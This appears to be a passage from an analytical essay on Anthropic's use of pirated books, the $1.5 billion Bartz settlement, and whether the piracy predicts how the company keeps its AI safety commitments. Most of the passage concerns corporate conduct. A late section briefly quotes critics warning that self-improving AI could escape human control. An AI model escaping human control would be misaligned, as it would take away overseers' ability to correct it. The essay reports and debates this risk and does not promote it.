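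Anthropic kept the files as it grew, which weakens its defence. After the authors sued in August 2024, it may have had a legal duty to preserve the files as evidence, and the settlement agreement excuses it from destroying anything it must preserve. Keeping them after that date is therefore weak evidence against it. But Anthropic does not have this excuse for the two years between the last download and the lawsuit. The agreement also lets it keep its scans of the same books.

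Anthropic switched to buying print books before the authors sued, although this was slower and more expensive than using the pirated files it already had. It is hard to see why a company indifferent to the law would have done so. This is good evidence of a real change in behaviour, but the motive on record is legal caution rather than concern for authors.

The change helped authors less than it might seem. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* describes the purchases as mostly used copies, and authors earn no royalties when a book is resold. Licensing would have paid them, but Turvey let the talks with publishers lapse. Anthropic argued in its answer to Gilbert that no functioning market existed for licensing his book to train models. That may well be true of a guide to *World of Warcraft*, particularly in 2021. The argument is less persuasive for major publishers in 2024, since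 another technology company soon signed a deal with one.

Chad Hummel, a lawyer who was not involved in the case, told Bloomberg Government at the time that the agreement was the first major settlement with a generative AI company. Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the same outlet that books average about $20 and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". At that price, one copy of every work in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, called the settlement "an excellent result", according to Lieff Cabraser, though mainly because of the warning it sent to other AI companies.

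How much credit Anthropic deserves for paying depends on why it paid. It agreed to terms only after Alsup had certified the class, and its own lawyers had described the payment in advance as coerced. That makes it hard for Anthropic to present the payment as an act of responsibility.

The Bloomberg Government commentary *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (2025) went further, suggesting that Anthropic may have lacked confidence in its fair use defence, since it had just raised $13 billion and could have afforded to keep litigating. This inference is weak. The settlement was about 2% of the maximum damages for the works it covered, so even a company that thought it would very probably win had good reason to pay.

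The cost was large but not crippling. According to Nolan, it came to nearly a third of the revenue Anthropic expected over the following year. It was also less than 1% of the company's $183 billion valuation. Anthropic appears to have kept to the terms since. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that it paid the first $450 million instalment on 19 August 2026, thirty days after the final approval. The last instalment is due early because the agreement requires this after any share offering that raises at least $10 billion, not because Anthropic volunteered.

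The remaining defence is that other AI companies did the same. Nolan reported that internal emails disclosed in the authors' suit against Meta suggest the company knowingly used LibGen, and Willison noted that Meta had listed Books3 among the training data for its first LLaMA model. If the music publishers are right about Mann's earlier download, someone at OpenAI had used LibGen too. It would then be unfair to single Anthropic out as the AI industry's pirate, since it may only have been the first to face a certified class and a trial date.

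According to Bloomberg Government, however, OpenAI had by then signed multimillion-dollar licensing deals with major publishers, partly to avoid lawsuits, while Anthropic had disclosed none. Anthropic therefore seems to have been behind at least one rival in paying for material in advance. The comparison can also only show that Anthropic was no worse than the rest of the industry. That would be a reasonable defence for Meta, but Anthropic asks the public, its employees and now its shareholders to believe it is more responsible than its competitors.

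## Whether the piracy bears on trust in Anthropic's safety promises

People who follow AI safety at first treated the case mainly as a threat to Anthropic's finances. After Alsup certified the class in July 2025, members of the effective altruism movement, some of whom had invested in Anthropic early, argued online about whether the damages could bankrupt it. Those who doubted it cited the odds on prediction markets, which were 22% in one small market that a court would order Anthropic to pay at least $1 billion and about 3% in another that it would go bankrupt. They were right that the company would survive, though within two months it agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

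In Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential*, the journalist James Ball also thought it possible but unlikely that the case would destroy the company. Anthropic had told the court that even a trial could cause it "irreparable injury", but Ball pointed out that companies typically have to show such harm to get a case paused. Lee, the Santa Clara law professor, had asked Claude to simulate the case thousands of times, and the results gave a 95% chance of damages above $1 billion and a 59% chance of damages above $10 billion. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence of what a jury would have done. Lee's more practical worry was that Anthropic might struggle to fund the bond it would need to appeal.

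Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought in *Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion to authors in landmark AI settlement* that the payment could "feel like a win" for Anthropic, because $3,000 a book was far below the $150,000 maximum.

Several of Ball's books were in LibGen, as was a JavaScript book that Willison had co-written, though Willison's book was not on the settlement's list. Neither writer concluded from the piracy that Anthropic's safety promises were unreliable.

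### Does breaking copyright law predict breaking safety commitments?

The main reason to think the piracy bears on trust in Anthropic's safety promises is that the decision to download the books resembles the decision whether to delay a powerful AI model. When Anthropic's leaders chose to download the books, the lawful route was slow and expensive, the people who stood to lose were outsiders, and nobody was likely to find out soon. Delaying a model likewise costs a company money immediately, most of the risk from the model falls on other people, and outsiders can't easily check what the company did. Amodei, who still runs Anthropic, approved the LibGen download, according to Mann.

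Copyright law also had a better chance of restraining Anthropic than the company's own safety policy does, because courts enforce copyright law and Anthropic can't amend it. Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy, and did so in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to stop training models without adequate safeguards. Kaplan cited competitors to explain that decision, and competition is also the most likely reason Anthropic was in a hurry for books in 2021. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development creates pressure to loosen them further.

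Some critics argue that a company that harms living people while building its product gives the public little reason to expect it to protect future generations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has made the related criticism that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm AI does now. Anyone who agrees could count the authors' losses as a safety failure in their own right, though Khlaaf's example was ordinary chatbot errors.

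The counterargument is that people don't treat all rules alike. Someone can think copyright law is outdated, or that copying a book to train a model harms nobody, and still be very worried about losing control of a powerful AI. Anthropic's founders say they started the company because of that worry, and have never said the same about copyright. The downloads also took place over about eighteen months, before the company had a product, and one episode is weak evidence of how it will behave in very different circumstances.

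A better test is whether Anthropic has kept a safety commitment when doing so was expensive. In late February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, in effect blacklisting it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attributed this to Amodei's refusal to remove safeguards from the company's AI model. In a single month, then, Anthropic gave up one safety commitment because of competition and held to another against the US military. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that it always chooses money or always chooses principle. The refusal may also have cost Anthropic less than it seemed to at the time, since the company's valuation had more than doubled by May.

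How much the piracy should lower anyone's trust depends on how likely a careful company would have been to do the same. Suppose someone at first thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be careful or careless about its promises. If 90% of careless AI companies would have pirated the books, and 60% of careful ones would have too, learning of the piracy should raise the estimated chance that Anthropic is careless from 50% to 60%. If only 10% of careful companies would have done it, the estimate should rise to 90%. These percentages are invented, but much of the disagreement is about how likely a careful company would have been to pirate the books.

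Ball wrote that many, if not most, of Anthropic's rivals had allegedly used pirated material in similar ways. This supports the higher figure only if those rivals are careful companies, and Anthropic's founders left one of them partly because they doubted it was careful.

The piracy therefore seems to justify a modest loss of trust, mostly in promises that Anthropic's leaders don't think matter much. It suggests that they will break a rule like that if it slows them down, but it is weaker evidence about rules they believe in. They might also break a safety commitment they once believed in if they came to see it as pointless, which is roughly how Kaplan described the commitment to pause. But the February decision is much more direct evidence of this risk than anything Anthropic did with books.

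### Was $1.5 billion a penalty or a price?

If Anthropic can treat breaking the law as an ordinary expense, the settlement gives it little reason to behave differently next time. Whether $1.5 billion is a lot of money depends on what it is compared with. The damages figures cover the 482,460 works in the settlement. The cost of buying the books assumes seven million copies at $20 each, the average price Desai gave.

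| Compared with | Amount | The $1.5 billion settlement is |
|---|---|---|
| Buying seven million books | $140 million | About 11 times as much |
| Minimum statutory damages | $362 million | About 4 times as much |
| Maximum statutory damages | $72 billion | About 2% |
| Expected yearly revenue, September 2025 | $5 billion | 30%, or three and a half months' revenue |
| Annualised revenue, mid-2026 | $47 billion | About 3%, or less than two weeks' revenue |
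| Valuation, September 2025 | $183 billion | About 0.8% |
| Valuation at the share offering, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.1% |

The mid-2026 revenue figure comes from SAN. The last valuation comes from *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which reported that the offering raised more than $81 billion.

The settlement was a penalty compared with the cost of buying the books. Anthropic paid about eleven times that cost and also bought print copies. It had to destroy the pirated copies, whereas a buyer usually gets to keep what they paid for.

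But a company deciding whether to break the law also considers the chance of getting caught. Even if Anthropic's leaders had known in 2021 that the bill would be $1.5 billion, piracy would still have looked cheaper than buying as long as they thought the chance of having to pay it was less than about 9%. This leaves out the cost of scanning print books and the value of having the text years earlier, which may have mattered most to them. Both would have made piracy more tempting.

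Nobody outside Anthropic knows what those years were worth. If, as the company says, the LibGen and PiLiMi files never went into a commercial model, it paid $1.5 billion for some experiments and a lot of unused text, which would be a poor bargain. But it may have been a very good bargain if the files helped produce Claude, even indirectly.

The payment was a serious cost to Anthropic at the time, since it came to more than a tenth of the money the company had just raised, according to Nolan. Critics often compare it with Anthropic's valuation, but the comparison is less useful than it looks, because the company's later growth doesn't make the payment a lighter penalty when it was imposed. The later figures do suggest that a payment of the same size would hardly deter Anthropic today.

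The settlement also made the cost of piracy more predictable for other AI companies with pirated libraries, which can now plan for about $3,000 a work instead of guessing what a jury would award within the statutory range. Experts told Nolan that it would probably serve as a benchmark for what other AI companies pay to settle similar claims. The Decoder's *Anthropic's $1.5B piracy settlement with book authors is a record loss* called the outcome the AI labs' biggest legal win, because the payment covers piracy and leaves Alsup's ruling on training in place.

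This matters for AI safety because Anthropic has argued for a similar approach to catastrophes. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to change SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law, so that the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of penalising them beforehand for inadequate precautions. Anthropic argued that the field was too new for the state to know which precautions to require.

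Anthropic's own copyright case is a fairly good example of how liability after the fact works. More than four years passed between the last download and the first payments to authors. The threat of damages up to $150,000 a work didn't prevent the downloads, although it may have later led Anthropic to buy books. Money can largely compensate an author whose book a company copied. It would do much less for the victims of a catastrophe, and the company responsible might not be able to pay.

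### The Gulf investment memo

In July 2025, days after Alsup certified the class, Amodei told staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Ball called this a major reversal. The company had turned down Saudi money the year before, and Amodei had written that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In the leaked memo, he acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and called this a "real downside".

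The threat of a potentially ruinous judgment may have led Anthropic to accept money it had refused on principle. If so, the piracy embarrassed the company and also led it to give up a commitment that had nothing to do with books.

Anthropic's finances give some reason to take the idea seriously. The company had raised just under $15 billion by March 2025 and expected to spend about $3 billion more than it earned that year, according to Ball. A judgment in the upper part of Lee's range would have exceeded all the money it had raised. Lee thought that in the worst case the company would have to file for bankruptcy or find new investors.

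But the timing shows only that the certification came first. Anthropic was already looking for money the day before, when the press reported that it was in talks to raise funds at a valuation above $100 billion. It had probably been considering large sovereign funds for some time, since they don't usually appear as potential investors within a few days. Amodei also gave a different reason in the memo, writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that Anthropic needed capital on that scale to stay at the frontier of AI. That is far more than it would have needed to settle with the authors, and its competitors' spending would have created the same pressure if nobody had sued.

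Ball also linked the memo to Alsup's decision to send the case to trial, but Alsup made that decision in June, about four weeks before the memo. Only the certification came within days of it.

Evidence that the lawsuit caused the decision would have to come from inside the company, such as board papers that discuss the lawsuit and the Gulf money together, or an earlier draft of the memo with a different conclusion. Without it, the most likely explanation is that competition drove the decision and the lawsuit at most made it more urgent. This explanation is unflattering to Anthropic. Amodei wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", and if ordinary competition was enough to change the company's mind, it may do so again.

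### Anthropic's standing since the settlement

Investors and customers don't appear to have minded the piracy much. Anthropic's valuation rose to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to SAN, and its annualised revenue reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion a year earlier. Its share offering on 19 November 2026 was the largest ever.

These figures show that the piracy didn't stop Anthropic from growing, but not that its reputation for responsibility survived, because people buy Claude and Anthropic's shares for many other reasons. Investors may even have welcomed the settlement, which replaced a possible $72 billion bill with a known one. The figures also don't show how fast the company would have grown without the case.

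Safety scorecards measure something closer to what the company promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025, two months after the parties announced the settlement. The institute concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers. Reviewers criticised Anthropic and several rivals for reversing earlier limits on military use.

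A company's place in such a ranking can change even if its treatment of authors doesn't, so the scorecards are poor evidence of whether the piracy damaged Anthropic's reputation. They are good evidence of what experts think about testing and oversight.

Complaints from inside the company have also been about issues other than piracy. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. One resignation can't establish what the rest of the staff think.

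The best evidence of what safety critics care about is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In the statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a broad group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technologists declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its interests. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

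The statement doesn't mention books, piracy or copyright, even though several signatories care a great deal about all three. They include Rasenberger of the Authors Guild, the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig, and Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI companies that license their training data. The $1.5 billion settlement was also among the best-known facts about the company they were criticising.

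The omission suggests that the organisers didn't regard the piracy as central to whether Anthropic is safe. But they also had a practical reason to leave it out. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signatories included open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some of them may well think that AI companies should be free to train on anything, and a sentence about pirated books might have put them off signing.

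The statement isn't fully independent of the scorecards either. Its signers include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and discussed the institute's July results in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president. The agreement between the statement and the scorecards is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it would be if two separate groups had reached the same view.

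Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the signatories disagree about most things but all see a danger in a company persuading itself that its dominance is good for everyone. The same criticism could apply to the book piracy if Anthropic's leaders told themselves that a safety-focused company needed the books to keep up. There is no public evidence that they reasoned this way in 2021, and according to Alsup, they wanted to avoid the slog of acquiring the books legally.
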